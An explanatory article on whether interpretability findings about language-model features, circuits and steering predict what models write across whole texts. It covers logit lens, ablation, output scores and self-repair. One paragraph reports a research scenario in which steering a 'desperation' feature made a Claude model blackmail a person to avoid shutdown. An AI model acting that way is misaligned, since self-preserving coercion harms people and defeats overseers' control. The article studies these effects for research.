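# Testing whether feature-level interpretability findings in language models predict behaviour in generated text

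## What a finding about a feature claims, and what generated text can add

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that looks inside neural networks to explain how they compute their outputs. In language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a typical finding is that altering something inside the model raises or lowers the probability that a certain word comes next. But people who use these models read whole paragraphs. Researchers need a separate experiment to test whether a finding about one word predicts a difference across whole texts that a reader could see or a program could count.

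Researchers might find that a model has an internal feature that favours the word "which" after a comma, as in "the bridge, which opened in 1932". If the finding bears on style, then strengthening the feature should give prose with more such clauses, and removing it should give prose with fewer. Such a finding is plausible, since *We Found an Neuron in GPT-2*, a 2023 post, described one neuron in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, that is crucial for predicting the word "an".

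### From a prompt to a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given a prompt, it computes one score for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Adding 0.7 to the logit of "which" alone roughly doubles its odds against every other token, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2.

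A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the prompt, and the model computes a fresh set of logits for the longer text. This loop runs until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Three decoding rules or settings come up constantly:

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time.
- Temperature divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax; values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it.
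- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9 to 0.95, and draws only from that set.

According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, people usually choose a temperature by ad-hoc experiment. The choice matters here because the same internal change can be visible in the text at one temperature but not at another.

Each generated token becomes part of the input for all later ones. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at every step, a 500-token text sampled without excluding unlikely tokens will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, and all later text will continue from it.

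### Features, circuits and ways to alter them

Between the prompt and the logits, a model passes long lists of numbers, its activations, through a stack of layers. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more readable units. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations whose strength they take to stand for one property of the text. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

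$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation (zero for most features on any given token), $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is what the SAE fails to capture. The SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions and still left 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained. A transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, predicts the output of one of the model's processing blocks from that block's input, so its features describe a step of the computation rather than a state, as an SAE's features do.

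Features come without names, so researchers label them by reading the passages on which each is most active. They often also apply the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into logits. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature would promote if the later layers did not alter its effect. For the invented feature, the passages would show commas before relative clauses, and "which" would be the highest-scoring token.

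A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one part of a model's computation. Marks and colleagues found their circuits by comparing the probabilities of two possible next tokens. They took pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured $m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. They defined a feature's importance as its indirect effect, which is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first prompt but the feature is set to its value on the second. Computing this for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, kept the features above a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them. To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

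On Pythia-70M, a very small research model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of that preference, while a circuit of plain neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The circuit studied in detail for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…", where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb that must agree with it, has 86 nodes. It contains features for the subject's number, features for the clause boundary and features that promote a singular or plural verb. This circuit is readable, but it recovers only 21% of the preference.

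An attribution graph is a map of this sort for one token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, builds such graphs from transcoder features. The graphs hold the model's attention patterns fixed, and the transcoders only approximate the model, so the paper treats each graph as a hypothesis and tests it by intervening in the model. The limit to one token applies to the whole method. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for this work, describes feature circuits as a tool for any behaviour "expressible as a single next-token prediction".

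The two basic interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. Steering adds to the feature or scales it while the model generates text. In the simplest form, $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"We found a feature for *which*-clauses" could mean any of these:

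1. The feature is active on text that contains such clauses.
2. Altering the feature changes the probability of "which" as the next token.
3. Altering the feature changes how often such clauses appear in the text the model writes.

A feature can respond to something in the text without making the model produce it. A feature that is active around relative clauses may only record that one has just occurred, which helps the model with some later task but doesn't make another one more likely. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show a feature of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. It is active on the word "primary", and the logit lens lists "primary" in various spellings, so its activations and the logit lens suggest the same label. Yet amplifying it hardly raised the probability of those words (a near-zero "output score"). When they amplified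 it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary", so the feature tracks a word in the input. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reported that, across several methods and tasks, choosing features by their activation statistics alone gives worse steering than is possible.

The third claim does not follow from the second, because steering can change next-token probabilities without changing the generated text. Suppose that after a certain comma, "and" has probability 0.40 and "which" has 0.10. Steering adds 0.7 to the logit of "which", raising its probability to 0.18 and lowering that of "and" to 0.36. This is a large next-token effect, but under greedy decoding the model still writes "and". If every comma is like this one, the steered and unsteered texts are identical. At another comma, "which" may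 rise from 0.01 to 0.02 but stay outside the set that top-p sampling keeps, so it is never sampled there.

The effect does appear under plain sampling, but it is small. Suppose a page has twelve commas, four of them in places where a relative clause could follow. If nothing else on the page changes, the expected number of *which*-clauses rises from 0.4 to about 0.73, or one extra clause every three pages. But other things do change, and the model may write "the bridge, which opened in 1932" where it would have written "the bridge that opened in 1932". This raises the count of "which" but not the count of relative clauses.

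It is also unsafe to assume that one feature covers every use of a word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. A "which" feature found on one prompt is probably one of several, and ablating it may leave others that still promote "which" elsewhere in the text. The prompts for the agreement circuit in Pythia-70M already contain the relative clause, so the circuit explains the verb that comes after but not how often the model would write such a clause unprompted.

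Hanna and colleagues provide one example of each measurement. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed features for Texas and strengthened features for California. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09 and "Sacramento" ranked first at 0.30, which is evidence for a claim of the second type. In the other example, they pushed features for Spanish below zero at every position while the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the continuation came out in English. This is an effect on generated text, though the text is short. A single pair of continuations is enough to show a change of language, but not a change as small as a few extra clauses per page.

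Raj (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along directions computed from contrasting answers (not SAE features). The effects were very stable on two-choice questions. Steering raised the probability of the answer token that matches the behaviour by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for tuning and 0.124 on new ones. Raj then had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and another language model, blind to the condition, scored the answers from 0 to 4.

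| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, changed as predicted when steered in either direction. Steering towards refusal produced slightly less refusal than no steering, and hallucination increased with steering in both directions. Nobody checked the judging model's scores against human ratings, and there were only 24 prompts, so the smaller differences are little evidence of a real effect. These limits don't easily explain the hallucination result, though, because the answer-token measure had predicted that the two directions would have opposite effects.

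Other evidence is more favourable to next-token tests. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, had GPT-4 rate the answers, and found that the steering method that did best on the multiple-choice questions also did best on most of the open-ended datasets. Because this result only compares methods, particular behaviours may still fail to transfer, and a finding about a particular feature still needs checking in generated text.

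A change in the text is also weak evidence on its own. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) successfully steered verb tense and aspect, but found that the topic sometimes changed too, especially when the model was free to write any sentence. If steering the "which" feature moved a model from recipes to legal prose, relative clauses might well become more common, but that would not show that the feature controls syntax.

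### What depends on the third claim

Attributing a model's wordy style to a feature is a claim about whole texts, and next-token results support it only to the extent that they carry over to generated text. The same applies to changing a model by steering it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that multiple-choice tests do not represent deployment, where steering has to hold across a full response rather than a single answer token.

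Monitoring is a partial exception, because the feature need not cause anything. A monitor that raises an alarm when a feature is active needs only a reliable correlation between the feature and what the model goes on to write. But that correlation is also a fact about generated text, and a causal link gives some reason to expect it to hold when the prompts change.

### The test in outline

1. Write down the internal evidence and what it predicts before generating anything: which feature, altered how strongly and in which direction, should move which property of the text, and which properties should stay still. Raj set a good precedent by fixing every steering setting on one set of data and allowing no second choice when it failed on another.
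2. Choose matched prompts, which are identical across conditions or differ only in the property under test, and plan a control intervention, an equally strong change to an unrelated direction. Without the control, any disturbance that makes the prose odd could pass for an effect of the feature.
3. Generate many texts with and without the intervention, using the same random draws in both conditions (a technique called Gumbel-max sampling is one way), so that chance contributes less to the difference.
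4. Measure the texts by a rule that leaves no room for taste. For the invented feature this means counting *which*-clauses and all relative clauses per sentence, along with signs of damage such as repetition or a shift of topic.
5. Compare the difference with what chance and the control intervention produce, and with the size that the next-token effect implied. If the texts turn out alike, and there were enough of them to reveal the predicted difference, the first two claims may still be true of the feature, but the third is not true at the strength and decoding settings of the experiment.

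## Which internal measurements indicate that a feature will change the output

The first step of the test is to write down the internal evidence for a feature and what it predicts. Before generating any long text, researchers can read the passages on which the feature is most active, look up its logit-lens tokens, alter it at one position and record the next-token probabilities, trace which later features it feeds into, or extract the whole circuit for a task. These measurements differ a good deal in how well they predict an effect on the output. Reading the passages is the most common method and, according to most of the evidence, the weakest predictor.

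### Passages on which the feature is active

Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked SAE features for this task by how closely their activations tracked the answer's probability across many prompts. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this disturbed the activations only a quarter as much as ablating the top-ranked one. They chose this example afterwards because it shows the contrast, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

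They also prove that the problem is general. Natural prompts move a model's activations only in some directions, while an intervention usually moves them somewhere that no observed prompt did. Two models could have the same activations and outputs on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the intervention. So no statistic computed only from activations and outputs on natural text can determine the size of an intervention's effect, or even its sign, without further assumptions about how the model responds.

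The passages support the prediction that the feature will be active again when the model reads similar text, but they don't support predictions about what the model will write.

### Logit-lens tokens

The logit lens gives evidence closer to the output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested the lens's predictions by ablation. In each layer of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B (an open model from Meta), they selected 100 features whose top ten tokens form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". They ablated each feature on the prompt where it is most active and recorded the change in the logit of its top token. The control was a feature of matched strength, active at the same position, whose top tokens form no coherent group.

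The selected feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Even a change of 0.8 logits alters a token's odds by a factor of more than two, so a coherent token list is good evidence of a next-token effect. But the test used the prompt that activates each feature most strongly. The feature is less active on ordinary text, so removing it there should have a smaller effect.

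Most features do not have a coherent token list in the logit lens. Under Liu and Deng's thresholds, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models have one, averaged over layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share ranges from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. Many features instead act on attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier positions to read from. When Liu and Deng ablated features identified from their weights as attention specialists, the effect on attention was typically at least nine times that of a matched control, and often far more. Such a feature could affect syntax, for instance by helping the model match a verb to its subject, without having a readable token list. An incoherent list is therefore not a reason to predict that the text will stay the same.

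### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues combined the logit lens with an intervention. They treat the 20 highest logit-lens tokens of a feature as its label, the set $\ell$. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that belong to this label:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

Here $T$ holds the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature very strongly, adding ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the most probable label token $t^*$ and combine its probability $p$ with its rank $r$ in the vocabulary $V$:

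$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(t^*)}{|V|}\right) p(t^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Because the vocabulary is so large, the bracketed term is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the model writes the feature's leading label token next after one strong intervention on the feature.

They scored 100 random features from every layer, 2,600 in Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reverses, and features in the layers between score low on both. Few features score high on both measures. A typical output feature, in layer 22 of one of the models, is labelled with "hair" and its variants and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a moderate steering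 strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess", and at a high strength it repeated "hair" over and over.

To find out whether the score predicts written text, they steered each feature on 50 short openings and let the model write up to 20 tokens after each. Generation success is the average number of label tokens per text, over the set of texts $S$:

$$\text{Gen Success} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} |\{t \in s : t \in \ell\}|$$

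For each feature, they discarded any strength that produced more than three label tokens per text. From the rest, they kept the strength with the highest ratio of success to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

Average success across all features was about 0.5 to 0.6 in both models. Among features with an output score above 0.9, it was 1.1 to 1.4, or roughly one label token in every 14 to 18 tokens. A threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60% of the features and raised average success by around 0.4, while random subsets of the same sizes brought no significant gain. The score also adds information beyond depth, since in the later layers alone, success started at about 0.8 and filtering raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4.

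The score and the success measure are not independent, though, because both count the same 20 logit-lens tokens. A feature that lengthened sentences without favouring any particular word would get a low score on both, and the correlation would look just as good. The experiment shows only that if a feature makes its label tokens likely after one prompt, at an extreme strength, it will also put them into short continuations of other prompts at a milder strength. This extends the finding from one token to generated text, but only for vocabulary. If the "which" feature had an output score of 0.9, one could predict more occurrences of "which" in the next 20 tokens, but not the number of clauses per sentence or what happens after a page.

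When Arad and colleagues steered with features that score high on both measures, the model often wrote a word that commonly appears beside the label instead of the label's leading word. For example, when they steered with a feature whose top token is "contact", the model wrote about "lenses". A researcher who counted only "contact" would have recorded the vocabulary prediction as a failure.

### Evidence from a separate judge

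A fairer test of the output score would measure success without using the label tokens. AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, comes closer to this. Another language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 for each of three criteria, which are including the target concept, fluency and following the user's instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature, from layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

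| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning for each concept) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

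Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered result with the figures AxBench first published. Their own unfiltered rerun is the like-for-like baseline, and against it the filter multiplies the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. When the filter discards a feature, it also drops that feature's concept, so the filtered average covers only the concepts that passed, while the published averages for LoRA and prompting cover all of them. The output score does help predict how a separate judge will rate the text, but less than the nearly threefold figure suggests.

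*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much they change the model's token confidence. In all three models it tested, features chosen this way steered better than features chosen by output score, so output score may not be the best output-based measure for choosing features to steer.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found evidence that activations can help identify features that change the output. They labelled Gemma 2 features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens in others. They kept only the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature. With an output-score filter added, these features came close to LoRA on AxBench, but not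 to prompting. The researchers also found that features selected from activations alone were "surprisingly causal" of their labels. Part of the trouble with activations may therefore be loose labels written after reading a few passages. However, the labels here are topics, and an effect on topic is easier to show than an effect on clause structure, since any mention of baseball counts.

None of these scores measures how strongly a feature must be steered, but the SAE's weights give some indication. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features whose directions lie close to many others needed much less amplification to make a model refuse a request than isolated features did. Side effects are harder to predict. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that steering is rarely clean, because its effect can vary between contexts and spread to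 other features.

### Ablation at single positions

Amplifying a feature far beyond its normal range shows what it can do to the output. Ablating it shows how much it contributes at its ordinary strength, which matters more for explaining why a model writes as it does.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word and its variants, the real features most similar to the invented "which" feature. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution and recorded the change in the logit of its word. As controls, they ablated other features with similar average activation from the same SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating the single-word features lowered the logit of their own word significantly more than ablating the controls did.

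A feature can pass a strict significance test and still have too small an effect on the text for a reader to notice. Ablating a feature for a function word, the class that includes "which", lowered the word's logit by 0.22 on average, and only 38% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. For nouns, the average fall was only 0.06. A fall of 0.22 takes "which" from a probability of 0.10 to about 0.08. If each page has four places where a relative clause could follow, the text will have one fewer *which*-clause every fourteen pages.

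It is also unclear how well these numbers apply where a writer would choose "which". Cho and colleagues measured the logit where the feature is active. For a feature that responds to "which", this will often be at the word itself, where the logit is for producing a second "which" immediately after it. To predict relative clauses, a researcher should run the ablation at commas that could introduce one.

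The prediction a feature supports also depends on its layer. Ablation in the late layers lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as in the early layers. Early ablations had little direct effect on the word but disturbed the following layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ablations did. A late feature therefore supports a prediction about its own word, but an early one only a vaguer prediction that something will change.

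The results also depend on which SAE supplied the feature. Cho and colleagues ablated features and used the logit lens at the same layer to check whether the word kept roughly the same rank. On Gemma-3-1B, it did for 91% of the features from one SAE family and 68% of those from another. For a third family, trained on Llama-type models, the figure was 96 to 98%, which suggests that other features carry the same information. An ablation result from one SAE is therefore weak evidence about a feature with the same label in another.

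Ablating thousands of features one at a time is slow, but a gradient gives a good estimate. For an intervention that changes the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$, and an output $F$ such as the log-probability of an answer, Guo and colleagues compute

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{x})^{\top} \nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

A gradient estimate multiplies the change in a feature by the local slope of the output and averages over prompts, which requires one backward pass per prompt. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the estimate had the right sign for 91 to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. A linear prediction fitted to activations had the right sign for 17 to 35%, which is worse than chance. This is probably because the fitted prediction uses only the last position of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier.

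This gradient has predicted the direction of next-token effects better than the other quick measurements. However, it only estimates the effect of small changes on one answer token, for prompts like those in the sample. To draw conclusions about prose, a researcher would have to compute it at many positions in ordinary text and average the results.

### Connections to later features

A feature in the middle of a model affects the output mostly through later features, so its connections to them should help predict its effect. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) test this idea in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a short research note from Anthropic. They start with a Claude model that answers "Green" to the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features active on this prompt look alike. Both are in the middle layers, have logit-lens tokens for green,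 and have top passages about green in computer code. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

The two features differ in their later connections, which the researchers rank with a measure called TWERA. It takes the weight linking two features and adjusts it for how the two are active together on real text. The feature that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that directly promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use, which suggested that it would matter on a prompt asking for such a code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The connections had therefore predicted both whether the feature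 would change the output and on which prompt.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changes the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates several times, seeing different information each time. The normalised rank is (p − 1)/(n − 1), where p is the correct feature's place in the ranking and n is the number of candidates. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ranking averages 0.5.

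| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating passages | 0.457 |
| Passages and logit-lens tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, this improves the correct feature's average rank from about 2.4 to about 2.1, where chance would give 2.5. The gain is modest, and the sample is only ten groups. If Opus ranks a group similarly each time, the average score for ten randomly ranked groups would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12, so even 0.355 is not clearly better than chance. Passages and logit-lens tokens were also bound to do badly here, because Goel and colleagues chose groups of features that looked alike on both descriptions. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

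Nearly all the outputs in the note are one word or one code. The exception comes from a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it, and it was the only one that made the model blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. The connections identified the feature that changed a whole response, but this is one success in one scenario.

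Researchers could check whether the "which" feature connects to features that promote "which" after commas, to features that track an open clause, or to something narrower such as legal boilerplate. The answer would help them choose prompts where an effect is likely, but would not help them predict how large the effect will be.

### Whole circuits

Circuits seem to offer more than single features, since they cover a whole task. To predict behaviour in new text, though, a circuit has to recur from one prompt to the next, and its removal has to damage its own task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five small open models. For each of 1,000 prompts $i$ they extracted a circuit $C_i$, the top 10% of units by estimated importance. The task circuit $S$ contains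 every unit that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

With large units (attention heads and whole processing blocks), median reuse across prompts was 88.6%, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With single neurons, reuse fell to 3.9% and the difference in accuracy loss grew to 29.4 points. SAE features, which Li and Subramani tried only in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific to their task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

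Removing a circuit of large units should damage writing in general, so if the model then wrote fewer relative clauses, that would be weak evidence that the circuit was specific to them. A feature circuit is more likely to be specific, but one extracted from a handful of prompts probably misses most of the features the model uses to write the next page. Changing the extraction method can also alter a circuit more than changing the task does. Two methods applied to the same task gave large-unit circuits with an overlap of 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either), whereas one of those methods gave an overlap of 0.56 for two different tasks.

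Such differences between circuits do not necessarily mean that the model computes anything differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model must write D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words differed, and some connections appeared for only one frequency band. By themselves, these differences would suggest that the model has a specialised mechanism for rare words.

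They then added each band's own connections to the core that all the circuits share and tested the result on every band. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band where they had found the connections. They call this mismatch between structure and effect phantom specialization. Much of the structural difference was noise, since only 1 to 2% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three repeated extractions. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small models to use different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt, and they could distinguish the mechanisms with the tests. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results to the one on copying.

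Makou and colleagues studied connections between attention heads and processing blocks, so their result may not carry over to circuits of SAE features. Both circuit studies also score only a single next token. But they are still relevant to how researchers write the prediction. If researchers find one circuit for *which*-clauses in legal prose and a different one in recipes, the two may well be interchangeable, so they shouldn't assume that ablating the first will change legal prose and leave recipes alone. Before generating pages of either, they should ablate each circuit on both kinds of prompt and compare the next-token effects.

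## How an effect on one token fades or grows across a whole text

Ablating a feature at one position changes a token's probability, for example lowering "which" from 0.06 to 0.03. To predict anything about a page of text, researchers have to turn that change into a rate. The simplest way is to add up the changes over every position where the feature is active.

### The expected change in a count

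Before each token, the model gives "which" some probability, and under plain sampling the expected number of "which" in a text is the sum of those probabilities. Suppose that ablation changes the probabilities but leaves the text before each position as it was. Over $n$ tokens, the expected count then changes by

$$\Delta N = n \cdot a \cdot \Delta p$$

where $a$ is the share of positions at which the feature is active and $\Delta p$ is the average change in probability at those positions.

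In an invented example, a feature is active at 4% of positions, and ablating it lowers the probability of "which" there from 0.06 to 0.03. The predicted loss is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.03 = 1.2 uses of "which" per 1,000 tokens. If the model normally writes 6 per 1,000, this is a 20% fall. A 250-token text would then have 1.2 on average instead of 1.5, a difference far too small to see without many texts.

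The active positions supply 0.04 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 2.4 of the 6 occurrences of "which", so even removing the word from all of those positions would cut the rate by only 40%.

The estimate ignores several things:

- decoding rules other than plain sampling at temperature 1;
- compensation by other components, if $\Delta p$ comes from the logit lens rather than from running the ablated model;
- other wordings of the same construction;
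- the effect of each changed token on all later text;
- any effect the feature has on tokens beyond the next one.

The first three usually make the effect on the text smaller than predicted. The last two can make it larger or smaller.

### Rare activity and the decoding rule

Researchers often measure a feature where it is most active, and those positions are rare. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied attention heads, which copy information between positions. They took many of their measurements on the 2% of tokens where a head contributed most to predicting the correct next token, because each head matters on few tokens. An effect of 0.5 logits on 2% of tokens, with none elsewhere, would average 0.01 logits over the text.

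The share of active positions also depends on the kind of text. If the invented feature is active at 4% of positions in legal prose but 0.5% in recipes, the predicted loss in recipes is only 0.15 per 1,000 tokens. Researchers should therefore measure $a$ and $\Delta p$ on text the model itself writes from the prompts they plan to use.

The decoding rule can then erase or enlarge the effect. To see how much, suppose that at every active position the token "and" has all the probability not assigned to "which".

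| Decoding | P("which") before | P("which") after | Loss per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 0.06 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With top-p at 0.95, "and" alone doesn't reach the threshold before the ablation (0.94) but does afterwards (0.97), so "which" is excluded and its loss of probability doubles. With top-p at 0.9, "which" was already excluded before the ablation. A real text will mix these cases, because each position has several possible tokens and their probabilities vary. Under greedy decoding, the ablation changes the choice only where "which" was the most likely token and the second most likely had at least about half its probability.

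### Compensation by other components

Removing a feature that contributes a lot to a logit may change the logit little, because later parts of the model compensate. This is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two effects together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

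Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary training text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the logit rose after the ablation, so an average repair rate is little help in predicting the effect in any one sentence.

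Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a rescaling step. Before computing the logits, the model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Another part came from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

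Backup components can hide an even larger effect. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three heads that chiefly supply the name reduces its 2.57-logit lead over "John" by only 0.28, because eight other heads that do little in the intact model take over. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ablating one feature may therefore have no effect simply because something else can do the same job.

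There is a dispute about whether anything really takes over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were pushing the other way all along. They worked with four chat models judging statements true or false, where one or two neurons carried over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal in those neurons by steps, and at each step measured how much a later component $r$ supported the verdict:

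$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 of them against the signal, and lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at two others fairly well. A component that switched on only after a failure would have given a flat line and then a rise. In this account, ablation only removes the signal that later components were already opposing. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. The tasks differ, though, and they tested their law only on true-or-false verdicts and the GPT-2 name task.

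If they are right, halving a feature's activation should have about half the effect of removing it, at least within the normal range, so researchers could measure compensation once and extrapolate. If backups switch on at some threshold, researchers would need to measure compensation at the exact strength they plan to use, which is the safer choice in either case.

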